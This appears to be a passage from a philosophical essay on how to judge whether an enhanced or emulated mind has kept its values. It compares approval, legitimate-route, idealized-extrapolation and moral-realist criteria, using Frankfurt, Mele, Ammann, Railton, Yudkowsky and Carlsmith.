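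The central objection to this criterion is that a change can cause people to approve of it, as with adaptive preferences. The enhanced mind judges the enhancement with capacities that the enhancement may have altered. Watson raised this objection against Frankfurt by asking about the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people to like the lives it assigns them. They might have all the second-order volitions Frankfurt requires. Watson conceded that his own account has the same weakness, since conditioning can shape a person's judgments of worth as easily as her desires.

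Watson also held that a person can reject some of her aims and principles only from the standpoint of others that she still accepts. This makes the difficulty worse, because Mira might object if an enhancement damaged one of her values, but if it replaced them all, she would have none of her old values left from which to object.

A made-up example shows how much this weakens approval as evidence. Suppose a mind has an even chance of having been corrupted, and 95 in 100 uncorrupted minds approve of their values afterwards. If corruption usually leaves the capacity to disapprove intact, perhaps only 20 in 100 corrupted minds approve. Approval then raises the probability that a mind is uncorrupted from 50 per cent to 95/(95 + 20), or about 83 per cent. But if corruption also causes approval, so that 95 in 100 corrupted minds approve too, the probability stays at 50 per cent. Disapproval can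 be more informative. If an enhanced mind is horrified by its new values, its overseers have a good reason to stop.

Frankfurt accepted that approval can have any origin. He thought people take responsibility for their characters by identifying with them now, however they came to have them. He had earlier allowed that a willing addict could be fully responsible for taking the drug even if someone else had deliberately made him an addict. He may be right about responsibility, but whether Mira kept her values depends on how her present values compare with her earlier ones, and her present wholeheartedness is a fact only about the present.

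### Approval that survives knowing its history

The best reply is to count approval only if it survives full knowledge of how the change came about. Suppose the engineers' records show that an adjustment dulled Mira's unease about broken promises a week before she first argued for breaking them. If she doubts her argument once her colleagues show her the records, her earlier approval depended on ignorance. The fox might likewise reconsider the grapes if he learned why he had called them sour. Approval can still count when someone has simply learned something. If Mira moved her donations because she read the evidence on insects, she can know this and still approve of the change, since the evidence is the reason she would give for it.

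Harman's cases show one limit of this reply. The young mother knows exactly how she came to love her child, and she is still glad she had the child. Even with this knowledge, her gladness does not show that she chose well or that she still cares about what she cared about before.

A corrupted mind may also judge its history by corrupted standards. Mira might read the records and honestly answer that the adjustment cured her of a superstition, and that her colleagues' values have causes too. Frankfurt would agree with her that a value's causes do not settle whether it is hers. Testing approval against history therefore helps when an enhancement has altered some of a mind's values, but only if the mind still cares where its values came from.

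Mira's colleagues could improve the test by asking her, before the enhancement, which ways of changing her values would discredit her later approval. She might write that they should ignore her defence of a new attitude to promises if that attitude appeared after a change to her emotions and before she had any new argument. The enhancement could not have shaped that instruction, because she wrote it first. But colleagues who followed it would be judging mainly by how her values changed, and her approval would count only if that process was already acceptable.

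## Third criterion: change by a legitimate route

Under Mira's own instruction, her colleagues would ignore any defence of promise-breaking that she adopted before she had an argument for it. The third criterion relies entirely on this kind of check, so it depends on how a mind's values changed, not how far. A woman who now rejects most of what she once lived by can pass if evidence and argument led her there, while a man fails if somebody slightly adjusted his tastes in his sleep.

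### Identical values, different histories

The philosopher Alfred Mele used a story about two colleagues to argue that how people acquire their values matters. Ann is a philosopher who works tirelessly at her teaching and research. Beth is just as talented, but she finds other pursuits more fulfilling and does only as much as she must. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so psychologists identify the values that drive Ann, and neuroscientists secretly implant them in Beth. In the version in 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019), Beth also wants to have her new desire, so she would pass a simple test of endorsement.

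Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, calls such pairs psychological twins. If only one twin holds her values autonomously, or as a self-governing person, the difference has to lie in their pasts. Weimer adds that the neuroscientists need not damage Beth's ability to criticize herself. If they make the new values central enough, she will use them to judge everything else about herself. Frankfurt would say that the twins do not differ in autonomy.

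For the question of preservation, a more useful comparison is with a second Beth, whom nobody manipulated and who came to love her work over ten years because her students kept surprising her. Both Beths' values have changed by the same amount, but on the third criterion, only the second Beth's changed in a way that respects what she cared about before.

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, tried to distinguish them using three conditions, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if all three hold. First, she did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception. The brainwashed Beth fails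 because the earlier Beth would presumably have objected if she had seen the neuroscientists at work. The second Beth passes if she could have watched her interest grow without wanting to stop it.

Christman later revised his account to ask whether a person would feel alienated from a value if she reflected now on how she got it. Weimer objects that the manipulated twin would use her implanted values to answer, the same weakness that the approval test had.

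Mikhail Valdman denies that origins matter. In *Autonomy, History, and the Origins of Our Desires*, he argues that a desire becomes a person's own through how she engages with it after acquiring it. On his view, the brainwashed Beth could make her diligence her own by deciding that it was worth keeping. A reply to Valdman, *Autonomy and History*, objects that requiring either proper origins or deliberate engagement demands too much. A man may love the sea because he grew up beside it, without ever considering whether he should.

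### Owning a value and keeping one

On Mele's own account, as Weimer reports it, a value is compelled if it came about in a way that bypassed the person's control over her mental life and, as a result, she cannot get rid of it. Control here means abilities such as assessing and revising one's own principles. Mele makes an exception if the person has, or once had, other attitudes that would support the new one. This exception helps with the awkward case in which a stroke destroys a mother's concern for her children and surgeons restore it by stimulating her brain. The surgeons bypass her reasoning, but they restore a value she had before.

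Mele also makes an exception for bypassing that the person arranged herself, so a change can meet his standard for autonomy without preserving her values. If she asked engineers to remove her scruples, she would own the result by that standard, though she would still have lost a value. Her consent also covers only the changes she agreed to, so an enhancement that dulls her unease isn't covered if she agreed only to better reasoning.

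Theories of autonomy are about whether a person's present values are her own. To use them to test whether values have been preserved, we have to add that a change the original person had reason to make does not count as a loss. This addition is open to dispute, because a nun who loses her faith after years of honest study has changed by a legitimate route but has still lost it. A defender can reply that she also cared about believing what is true, and that this older commitment led her to give up her faith. The reply is convincing only where an older commitment did lead to the change.

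Acquiring a value by a legitimate route is also not enough if the person can no longer reconsider it. Mele describes Alice, an addiction specialist who carefully decides to become addicted to heroin so that she can study the experience. Later she judges the experiment too dangerous and finds that she cannot stop. Weimer concludes that people must keep the ability to notice when a value needs review and to act on the result. He allows that some values may be hard to drop, so Martin Luther could say that he was unable to recant and still hold his beliefs autonomously. We would doubt his autonomy only if someone had shown him good evidence that the passages he relied on were forgeries and he had been unable to take it in. By this standard, an enhancement that the original person chose freely would still fail if it left her unable to reconsider the values it produced.

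Emulations raise the question of how much history this criterion requires. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, imagines a cloned body that has never been conscious and that receives a copy of a normal adult's psychology, including false memories. It lives for one minute and makes one decision. Mele does not say whether it is responsible for that decision, and for such reasons he requires only that an agent lack a certain kind of history, such as recent manipulation. If Mira had to develop a value herself to own it, and if an emulation is a new individual, then she owned none of her values on the day she was switched on. Under Mele's weaker requirement, she could have owned all of them.

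### Self-determination as a test

Nora Ammann applied the distinction to AI safety in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. She argued that human values are malleable, that they can change legitimately or illegitimately, and that AI systems increasingly affect which changes people undergo. She judges the legitimacy of a change by the process that produced it, partly because a change in values also alters the standard the person would use to judge it.

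Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely until he hears what his friend hears. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Ammann proposes judging such changes by how self-determined they are, including whether the person could have slowed, stopped or redirected the process. Daniel could have stopped at any time, but Elsa largely could not.

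Ammann regards this test as a starting point and gives a case it does not settle. Finley comes to love jazz because a recommendation system keeps playing videos about it. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley was not looking for anything either, and such systems can exploit compulsive habits. Theories of autonomy have the same problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, philosophers widely agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy, but it is very hard to say how these differ from ordinary influences.

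A commenter on Ammann's argument objected that a good change may come by a bad route, like crossing a hanging bridge on which stopping halfway would be dangerous. A person might endorse a change both now and after learning much more, but be unable to correct course while it happens. Many enhancements could be like this, since a half-rebuilt mind may be worse off than the old one or the new one. The commenter proposed calling such changes illegitimate but acceptable.

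Ammann took this objection seriously and admitted that her criterion is limited in ambition. It would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful. She preferred to accept such losses, partly because nobody knows what a person's better-informed self would endorse, or whether there is only one such self. Her caution makes sense for an augmentation project. But the commenter's case shows that being able to stop partway is a safeguard, and that another safeguard, such as a tested way of undoing the change afterwards, can sometimes replace it.

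Another commenter argued that people never want their real final values changed, so any change worth allowing must be in instrumental values. This leads back to the first criterion. But the commenter conceded that people do not reliably tell the two kinds apart, which leaves a role for legitimate change in finding out which values are final.

Mele's recent cases suggest that how far a change moves someone from their old values matters too. In one, manipulators give an exceptionally kind woman the values of a ruthless killer overnight, and she seems not to be responsible for what she does the next morning. In another, Phil is a generous man who has long believed that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons make him believe that people do, and change nothing else about him. When he wakes up, he spends the day helping to build a house for charity, as he often does. Few readers would deny him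 credit for that. The routes are equally bad, but Phil keeps his generosity while the woman loses her kindness. A criterion based only on the route would miss this difference.

### Errors the earlier view can recognize

In *Sources of the Self* (1989), Charles Taylor offered a way to identify a change of view as an improvement without first deciding which values are correct. He compared views in pairs, and called the move from one to the other an epistemic gain if, for example, it removed an error that someone holding the earlier view could recognize, such as a contradiction or an overlooked consideration.

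The man who wanted to be fair but opposed votes for women may have made a gain of this kind. Suppose he excluded women because he thought them incapable of judging public affairs, and then met several who judged better than he did. He could see that he had been wrong by his own idea of fairness. To return to his old view, he would have to forget what he had learned. The brainwashed Beth went through no such step, and her neuroscientists could have reversed the operation as easily as they performed it. Taylor's idea does not guarantee that everyone ends up with the same values, since people who meet the same arguments in a different order may make different gains.

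In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe a survey they built partly on this idea, as a step towards training language models on human values. They called one value wiser than another in a given context if someone who had learned to choose by it would no longer need the other. The other could become unnecessary because the wiser value clarified what had really mattered, or balanced it against something else.

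The researchers recruited 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three messages that a chatbot might receive: from a Christian girl considering an abortion, from a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do homework, or from someone asking what weapons the January 6th rioters used. An interviewer built on the language model GPT-4 asked what they would pay attention to in answering, and summarized their replies as a value. Participants then read three stories written by GPT-4 about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers recorded a link between the two values.

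The result, called a moral graph, contained 85 values and 100 links, with only one small cycle. Participants thought, for example, that it was wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of viewpoints. 89 per cent thought their own value was placed fairly, between one that others rated wiser and one that others rated less wise.

This is some evidence that people with different politics can agree on which changes are gains. But nobody in the study had to undergo the changes, and the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to make each one look like a plausible gain. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A good writer could tell Beth's brainwashing as a story of growth. GPT-4 also proposed which values to compare, so there may be few cycles partly because its proposals were consistent with one another. A fairer test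 would show some readers an equally polished story of the reverse change. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent AI could one day add links for people to check, but such an AI would also write more persuasive stories.

### Changes made directly to the brain

Suppose engineers enlarge a manager's working memory, which holds the few items a person can think about at once. The operation bypasses her reasoning, because the engineers do not persuade her of anything. If bypassing her reasoning made every later change in her values illegitimate, no direct enhancement could meet this criterion.

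But Mele's condition concerns how a person comes to have a particular value, and the operation has not given her one. Suppose she has always believed that pay should depend only on results, and also that nobody should earn less because of bad luck, but she could never keep both principles in mind while setting a salary. With her larger memory she can, and she sees that her worst-paid salesman earns less only because he was assigned a poor district, so she stops paying by results alone. Her own reasoning changed her mind, and the larger memory only made that reasoning possible. If the engineers had instead made her indifferent to bad luck, they would have installed the new attitude. The criterion should therefore apply to the step at which a value changes, which may come long after the operation.

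This answer depends on engineers being able to alter capacity without altering motivation. The two are separate in decision theory but may not be in the brain, as dopamine's role in both memory and reward suggests. Even a change to capacity alone would affect feelings indirectly. Someone who can keep forty strangers in mind may feel more for them than when she could picture only three. That is no cause for suspicion if she always felt for the people she pictured, but it would be suspicious if the same picture now moved her more or less than before. Whether anyone could enlarge a human memory without changing any such responses is an open empirical question.

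Mira's change in donations passes this criterion if she made it because of evidence about insects. It can pass even if she now gives insect suffering more weight, which the refined version of the first criterion ruled out. She may have noticed that she had discounted insects only because they look strange, and the original Mira could have recognized that as an error.

Her broken promises are harder to judge, because the engineers may have changed both her reasoning and her unease. If they can separate those changes, they could run four copies of the original, giving one better reasoning, one dulled unease, one both and one neither. If the copy with only better reasoning also begins to break harmful promises, argument probably changed her mind, and her colleagues can ask whether it exposed an error the original would have recognized. If the copy with only dulled unease breaks them, her arguments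 look like excuses. If only the copy with both changes breaks them, unease had been holding back a conclusion that her reasoning supported, and her colleagues would still have to decide whether the unease was a prejudice or a warning.

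## Fourth criterion: agreement with what the original would value if idealized

If the original Mira had known more and reasoned better, she might have been able to say whether her unease about broken promises was a prejudice or a warning. The fourth criterion, idealized extrapolation, relies on this possibility. An observer specifies some improvements to the original, such as more facts, fewer errors or a more vivid imagination, and works out what this improved self would want the original to want. By this criterion, the enhanced mind has kept its values if what it actually values matches the answer.

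The improved self does not have to exist for us to predict what it would value. Doctors make a modest prediction of this kind when they ask what an unconscious patient would have chosen if he had known his prospects.

### Four ways to improve a judge

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives examples of desires that improve with information. A thirsty man stops wanting to drink a glass of liquid when he learns that it is poison. Someone eager to see a man hanged loses the wish when they learn that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. Philosophers have built several theories on cases like these, mostly to explain what is good for a person or what she has reason to do, so applying the theories to enhancement takes an extra step.

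Peter Railton proposed one of the best-known accounts of idealization in his article "Moral Realism" (1986). He imagined giving a person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full information about himself and his circumstances, to produce an idealized version called A+. As *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains, Railton asked what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position, rather than what A+ wants for himself. This avoids a mistake, because what A+ wants for himself may not suit A. A+ has no use for a street map, since he already knows every street, but he would want A to carry one.

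David Lewis, in the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), required less knowledge and emphasized imagination. Roughly, he held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. By valuing he meant wanting to want, much like Frankfurt's second-order desires. The ideal condition was imagining the thing fully and accurately, which does not require knowing every truth. An example in Carlsmith (2021), *On the limits of idealized values*, fits this condition. Denny wants to buy a grand piano, though he knows that giving the money to a malaria charity would save several lives. If he vividly imagined what saving those lives would mean, he would want to give the money away, without having learned any new fact.

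Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), asked what people would want if they were fully rational, meaning that they had no false beliefs, had all the relevant true ones, and deliberated well. For Smith, deliberating well includes making desires fit together, by dropping those that clash with the rest and adding those that would help to justify the rest. Reasoning alone could therefore change a final value. Smith also expected all fully rational people to end up with the same desires, but a test of value preservation does not need that assumption, because it compares a mind only with its own original.

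Like Railton, Smith treated the ideal self as an adviser, and he illustrated this with Watson's losing squash player. A fully rational version of the player would cross the court and shake his opponent's hand. The real player is so angry that he would hit his opponent if he got close, so his rational self would want him to leave the court instead.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to specify what a superintelligent AI should do for humanity. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. In a sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky called this kind of wanting "volition". He proposed that the AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

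The third condition most distinguishes his proposal from the others. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve because he hates him, but claims the reason is that Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky did not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. He added the condition about growing up together because people do not form their values alone. The word "coherent" refers to a later stage, at which the AI combines everyone's extrapolated wishes and acts where they agree strongly enough. To judge whether one enhanced mind has kept its values, we need to extrapolate only that person's wishes.

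### What the criterion allows

Idealized extrapolation permits very large changes. In another of Carlsmith's examples, Betty feels passionately about a cause, but she would reject the feeling if she learned that it came from a desire to impress a friend. If enhancement helped her understand herself better, she might abandon the cause she had built her life around, and she could still meet this criterion despite the great change in her dispositions. She would fail it if a faulty enhancement made her love the cause twice as much for no reason, because better knowledge or reasoning would not have produced that increase.

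Betty's own approval would not be enough for her to count as keeping her values in the second case. The criterion also does not depend on how the change came about. A man who lost a prejudice through a blow to the head could still have kept his values, if he would have dropped the prejudice on reflection. Brainwashed Beth might even meet the criterion, if her earlier self would have come to love hard work after understanding it better. Her dean would still have wronged her by interfering with her mind, but it would not follow that she had lost her values.

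Some of the criterion's appeal may come from examples that are too easy. Loeb's thirsty man and Yudkowsky's Fred are mistaken about how to get something they already want, so the refined first criterion, which held utilities fixed while beliefs improved, can handle both. Carlsmith suspects that people accept idealization because they picture it as correcting such mistakes. The main objections concern harder cases, where idealization does more than that. An idealized Betty rejects an attitude because of its origin, and a mind with conflicting principles would have to decide which to give up.

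### Whether one judge could know enough

Richard Brandt held that a person should be guided by the desires that would remain after what he called cognitive psychotherapy, which meant repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman (1988) objected that the same facts can affect people differently depending on how someone presents them. He discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor deciding whether to take a job in Los Angeles. A film of the professor's life there, a novel about it and a table of salaries and commuting times could all be accurate and leave him with different preferences. So there is no single answer to what he would prefer after vivid exposure to the facts.

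David Sobel added in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that to compare two lives fairly, the judge would have to know what each is like for the person living it. If she lived many lives in sequence, then after many first kisses she could no longer experience one as a person who has never kissed anyone. If she instead forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, she would remember having judged the world as a monk and as a soldier, and would need some further standpoint from which to combine the two verdicts. Sobel concluded that the whole approach was unworkable.

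Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, makes a related point about choices such as that between a religious and a secular life. Either choice would make us in a sense a different person, with different loves and aversions, and it is hard to see who could compare the two lives. Rosati also questions the ideal adviser's authority. According to a review by Norlin (1995), she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Someone might not care what a vastly better-informed version of herself would choose, particularly if that version had lost the ideals she now tries to live by.

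Beaulieu (1997) replied in a thesis that a person's ideals are among her present motives, so the adviser can take them into account. Yudkowsky's condition about becoming the people we wish we were takes ideals into account in much the same way. This weakens Rosati's objection about authority, but it does not help a judge who has to combine the experiences of a monk and a soldier.

The idealized adviser might also be too strange to give useful advice. Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), argued that the limits removed by idealization help to shape what we value. For instance, people value patience partly because waiting is hard for them, and a mind that never felt time pass might not value it. Carlsmith illustrates the same worry with "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. Galaxy Joe cannot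 explain the appeal of these patterns to the ordinary Joe and thinks they are probably not conscious, but he insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doubts that we would let a galaxy-brained version of a dog decide whether to put the dog down, and he asks why humans should be different.

One way to answer these objections is to demand less of the judge. Murphy allowed that a theory with a more modest information condition might escape them. This reply is promising for preservation, because the judge need only consider the points where the original and the enhanced mind differ. A judge of Mira's values needs to understand promises and insects, but doesn't need to know what every possible first kiss is like. The judge can also be imperfect. People compare ice creams reasonably well even though one flavour affects the taste of the next, especially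 if they rinse their mouths and vary the order.

Because the adviser is strange, its advice needs a different limit. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that a person's fully informed self cannot reasonably want her to want something that would be irrational for her to want. The fully informed self therefore cannot base its advice on changes of desire that it could not justify to her. Galaxy Joe's mirrors fail this condition. But the condition may also exclude real discoveries that the original lacks the capacity to follow.

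Yudkowsky proposed a compromise based on an extrapolation's "distance" from the present self. The distance is short if the present self would readily agree with the extrapolation once someone explained it, and long if the present self would find it incomprehensible. He would give a distant self's warnings more weight than its positive instructions. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp. Yudkowsky thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. This is a sensible rule for acting under uncertainty, but it does not settle whether the distant self has kept the original's values.

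### Why idealize at all

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asked the more basic question of why a person's idealized desires, rather than her actual ones, should determine what is good for her. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) sets out this challenge and tries to answer it. The ordinary reason for idealizing is accuracy. We charge a watch's battery because the time does not depend on the watch, and a working watch tracks it better. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be nothing to improve. Enoch was criticizing theorists who hold that a person's idealized desires make things good for her, and do not merely help her find out what is good. He argued that they therefore cannot appeal to accuracy. They could say that idealized desires yield more plausible verdicts than actual ones, but he thought this looked like adjusting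 a theory to get answers one already wanted.

Sobel replied that the idealization tracks what each option would really be like. A woman may want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Sobel would say that she wants the marriage as she imagines it, and that only a desire formed with an accurate picture is fully a desire for the real marriage. This explains why accuracy matters without appealing to an independent fact about what is good for her. He added that someone trying to rig a theory would be unlikely to choose an ideal judge whose opinions nobody can work out. Enoch was unpersuaded and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

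Sobel's reply is convincing for mistakes about what a thing is like. It gives less guidance when a person wants two things, understands both, and cannot have both. Someone may know exactly what being loyal and being fair would each be like, and he could not learn how to weigh them from more accurate forecasts.

When we ask whether values were preserved, the force of Enoch's objection depends on whether the original already had a settled value. If it did, the extrapolation has a fact to track, and we can improve the method to track it better, just as we charge a watch to keep it accurate. Carlsmith imagines a robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips!" into the part of its design that fixes its utility function. Anyone could check whether an enhanced version had kept this goal by reading that part, without idealizing the robot. People have no such part that we know of, so extrapolation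 can be a way to detect a value that was hard to see. But if the original had not settled what it valued, there was no value to detect, and whoever chooses the method of extrapolation helps to choose the answer.

### Choosing the standard of "better"

Carlsmith's charge of circularity concerns the choice of how to idealize someone. Suppose a novel regularly turns altruists into egoists without containing falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If her idealized self has to read everything, she will become an egoist and regard the book as a revelation. But if the book is a form of brainwashing, her idealized self should avoid it. Requiring her idealized self to be "fully informed" does not settle whether the book is a revelation or brainwashing.

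The original person could use her present attitudes to choose the standard for idealization, but she may be torn about standards as well as values, and her present view of how to improve herself may itself need improving. Some people would prefer never to examine certain beliefs. If that preference set the standard, their idealized selves would never learn whether those beliefs are true.

If she asks instead which standard her idealized self would choose, she must already know how to idealize herself. Carlsmith compares this to using the best voting procedure to decide which voting procedure is best. It is also not enough for a method to produce a mind that approves of it, since brainwashing can do that too. Adding further checks does not obviously solve the problem. If the check is a panel of ten copies of her thinking for a thousand years, one can ask why it should not be a hundred copies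 thinking for a billion years.

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested that people could first make small, fairly uncontroversial improvements, such as removing an urgent danger that keeps them from thinking, and then let each improved self help choose the next. He granted that even the first steps involve value judgments and that the hard questions return later. His suggestion supports deferring to a somewhat wiser self, but it does not define wisdom neutrally. An observer who uses this criterion should therefore write down the standard of wisdom and, if possible, have the original accept it before the enhancement.

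### The same arguments in a different order

Even an agreed standard might not give a single answer. In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, Egan (2012) treats the possibility that people's responses will not converge as a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's. Carlsmith points out that a single person's responses might not converge either, because the order in which she learns things may affect what she ends up valuing.

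Suppose Ruth has £20,000 to spare. Her brother needs it to keep his house, and a charity could use it to save four strangers. Her outlook starts at 50 on an invented scale from 0, where only people close to her count, to 100, where everyone counts equally.

Two arguments bear on her choice. The pond argument, adapted from Peter Singer, is that she would ruin an expensive coat to rescue an unknown child from a pond, and that distance alone cannot make a child matter less. The marriage argument, adapted from Bernard Williams, is about a man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning. He should simply save his wife, and if he first checks whether impartial morality permits it, something is missing from his love for her.

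Suppose the pond argument moves anyone at 30 or above to 80, while people below 30 explain it away by saying that standing in front of a child creates a special tie. Suppose also that the marriage argument moves anyone at 70 or below to 20, while people above 70 explain it away by saying that loyalty is only a useful habit that makes most people happier.

If Ruth hears the pond argument first, she moves from 50 to 80. The marriage argument then leaves her at 80, and she gives the money to the charity. If she hears the marriage argument first, she moves from 50 to 20. The pond argument then leaves her at 20, and she helps her brother. In both cases, hearing either argument again changes nothing. The two possible Ruths know the same facts, have heard the same arguments, and are each consistent, but they disagree about what matters.

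Even a better reasoner who noticed the effect of order might not correct for it. On learning about her other possible self, each Ruth could conclude that the other had been unlucky to encounter a seductive argument before she was ready for it. If each Ruth returned to 50 instead, neither outlook would really be stable. Presenting both arguments at once would avoid the problem, but only by adding another rule, and the result might then depend on which argument was better written.

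Carlsmith considers two further replies. The first is that different orders and methods of idealization may lead to roughly the same place, though nobody has shown this. The second is that we may be able to tolerate some disagreement among the results. "Bald" is vague, but some people are clearly bald. Similarly, hardly any plausible idealization of Carlsmith would devote itself to eating bricks, so an enhanced Carlsmith who did would clearly have lost his values.

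This tolerance suits a test of preservation. An enhanced mind could pass if its values match any result that the agreed standard permits, just as the woman who could not rank life as a nun against life as a painter could choose either. But someone else may choose the result. Engineers who want Ruth's money for their charity can let her hear the pond argument first. Her new outlook would match one of her permitted extrapolations, even though the engineers had chosen it for her. Observers should therefore either vary the order of the arguments and accept only changes that occur in every order, or make sure that nobody with an interest in the outcome controls the order.

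### Deciding what to value

Carlsmith's charge of passivity applies to people who treat an ideal self as an authority they must obey. Suppose a woman believes she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then she gets full information. Under her principle, she should now do whatever she would do in her present situation, which doesn't help her choose. Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values, by making choices that aren't meant to match any earlier standard. When a friend worried that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self even if every method of idealization led to it.

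One reply is that the problem arises only for some versions of the theory. Carlsmith allows that a desire can arise without a decision, so an account based on what the idealized woman would desire need not leave her waiting for her own decision. A defender can also consult an ideal self without promising to obey it. Carlsmith does this with an imagined ghost that can travel anywhere and witness any life but is not much smarter than he is. He trusts it partly because it remains familiar.

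His conclusion is still plausible for questions the original never settled. If Ruth had no view on whether strangers count as much as her brother, an enhanced Ruth who decides that they do has added a value without abandoning an old one. But if self-creation has no limit, "preservation" means nothing, because a corrupted mind could describe every loss as self-creation. Carlsmith admits that he has no full account of how such choices avoid being arbitrary. The natural limit is whatever the original had settled, including any settled wishes about how to decide its remaining questions.

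### Mira and her idealized self

Suppose Mira's engineers made exactly the improvements that the standard specifies and changed nothing else. The enhanced Mira would then be the extrapolation itself. One hope for emulation is that we could make people wiser and see what they value, instead of guessing. But the enhanced Mira would match the standard by definition, so her colleagues would learn nothing by comparing her with it. They would have to show that the engineers changed nothing else, which they doubt.

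Railton asks what the improved self would want the original to want. The enhanced Mira might want the original to go on keeping every promise, because the original could not reliably tell which promises would do harm. She could still break harmful promises herself while having the same final values as the original. A fair test would therefore be based on what the idealized original would want for a mind with the enhanced Mira's abilities.

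A real enhancement would probably make the specified improvements imperfectly and have some side effects, so the enhanced Mira's opinions would be fallible evidence of the extrapolation. Her colleagues could test whether the order of the arguments matters by giving the same arguments to several enhanced copies in different orders. If every copy decided to break harmful promises, order would not explain the decision, but a fault shared by all the copies still might.

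The enhanced Mira could also challenge the extrapolation by rejecting the standard behind it. Suppose the original thought that good judgment includes vivid sympathy for the person one lets down, and the enhanced Mira calls that sympathy a bias. Her colleagues would then have two extrapolations, one by each standard. They should give priority to the one based on the original's standard, because a corrupted Mira would also be likely to revise the standard in her own favour. She could overcome this presumption by showing that the old standard fails in ways the original could recognize, for example because the original's sympathy always went to the person in the room and never to those who would suffer if she kept her word.

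Her donations do well on all four versions. Better evidence about insects, a more accurate picture of their lives if they have experiences, and less prejudice about how they look would all tend to move the original towards helping them. The versions give different results for her promises. Smith's emphasis on desires that fit together favours the enhanced Mira if the original's main concern was suffering, because a rule of keeping promises even when everyone is worse off fits badly with that concern. On Yudkowsky's version, much depends on whom the original wished to become. If she wanted to be someone whose word never depended on her latest calculations, and would still have wanted this after learning its drawbacks, then the enhanced Mira has lost something the original valued. If she had no settled wish of that kind, her values could have developed in either direction, and the enhanced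 Mira passes unless somebody chose the direction for her.

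## Fifth criterion: fidelity to moral truth

The first four criteria depend on how the enhanced mind relates to the original. Moral realists can offer a standard outside both minds. If some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, the original may have been wrong about them, and her values may change because she has discovered the truth.

Aristotle thought people could justly go to war to capture slaves. Suppose engineers had enhanced a Greek who agreed with him, and the man came to regard slavery as monstrous. An overseer who then restored the man's old values from a backup would have brought back a mistake.

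Under the fifth criterion, a mind that was trying to value what is really good keeps its values when it comes closer to doing so. The mind must have been trying, because becoming better does not preserve the values of someone who never cared about being right. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) borrows Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximize suffering. An enhancement that made this Caligula kind would improve him by replacing his values. If he stayed cruel after learning more and reasoning better, he could pass the fourth criterion, but a moral realist could still say he was wrong.

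### Caring about what is right and caring about honesty

In *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, Lillehammer (1997) distinguishes two ways of wanting to do what is right, using W. V. Quine's example of a man who may want any sloop at all or one particular sloop. A person with a *de dicto* desire wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. A person with a *de re* desire wants to do particular things that she believes are right, such as telling the truth or helping her friends, because of what those things are like.

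If the original Mira's only final value was doing whatever is right, that value never changed. Suppose she was 90 per cent sure that a promise binds even when keeping it does harm, and the enhanced Mira, after more thought, is only 5 per cent sure. Her conduct changes because a probability has changed, just as a donor might give differently after learning more about a charity, except that Mira's probability concerns a moral claim.

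A corrupted Mira could also say that she has always wanted to do what is right and now knows what that is. Her colleagues would therefore have to judge whether her new beliefs are closer to the truth, and they could do so only by relying on their own moral beliefs.

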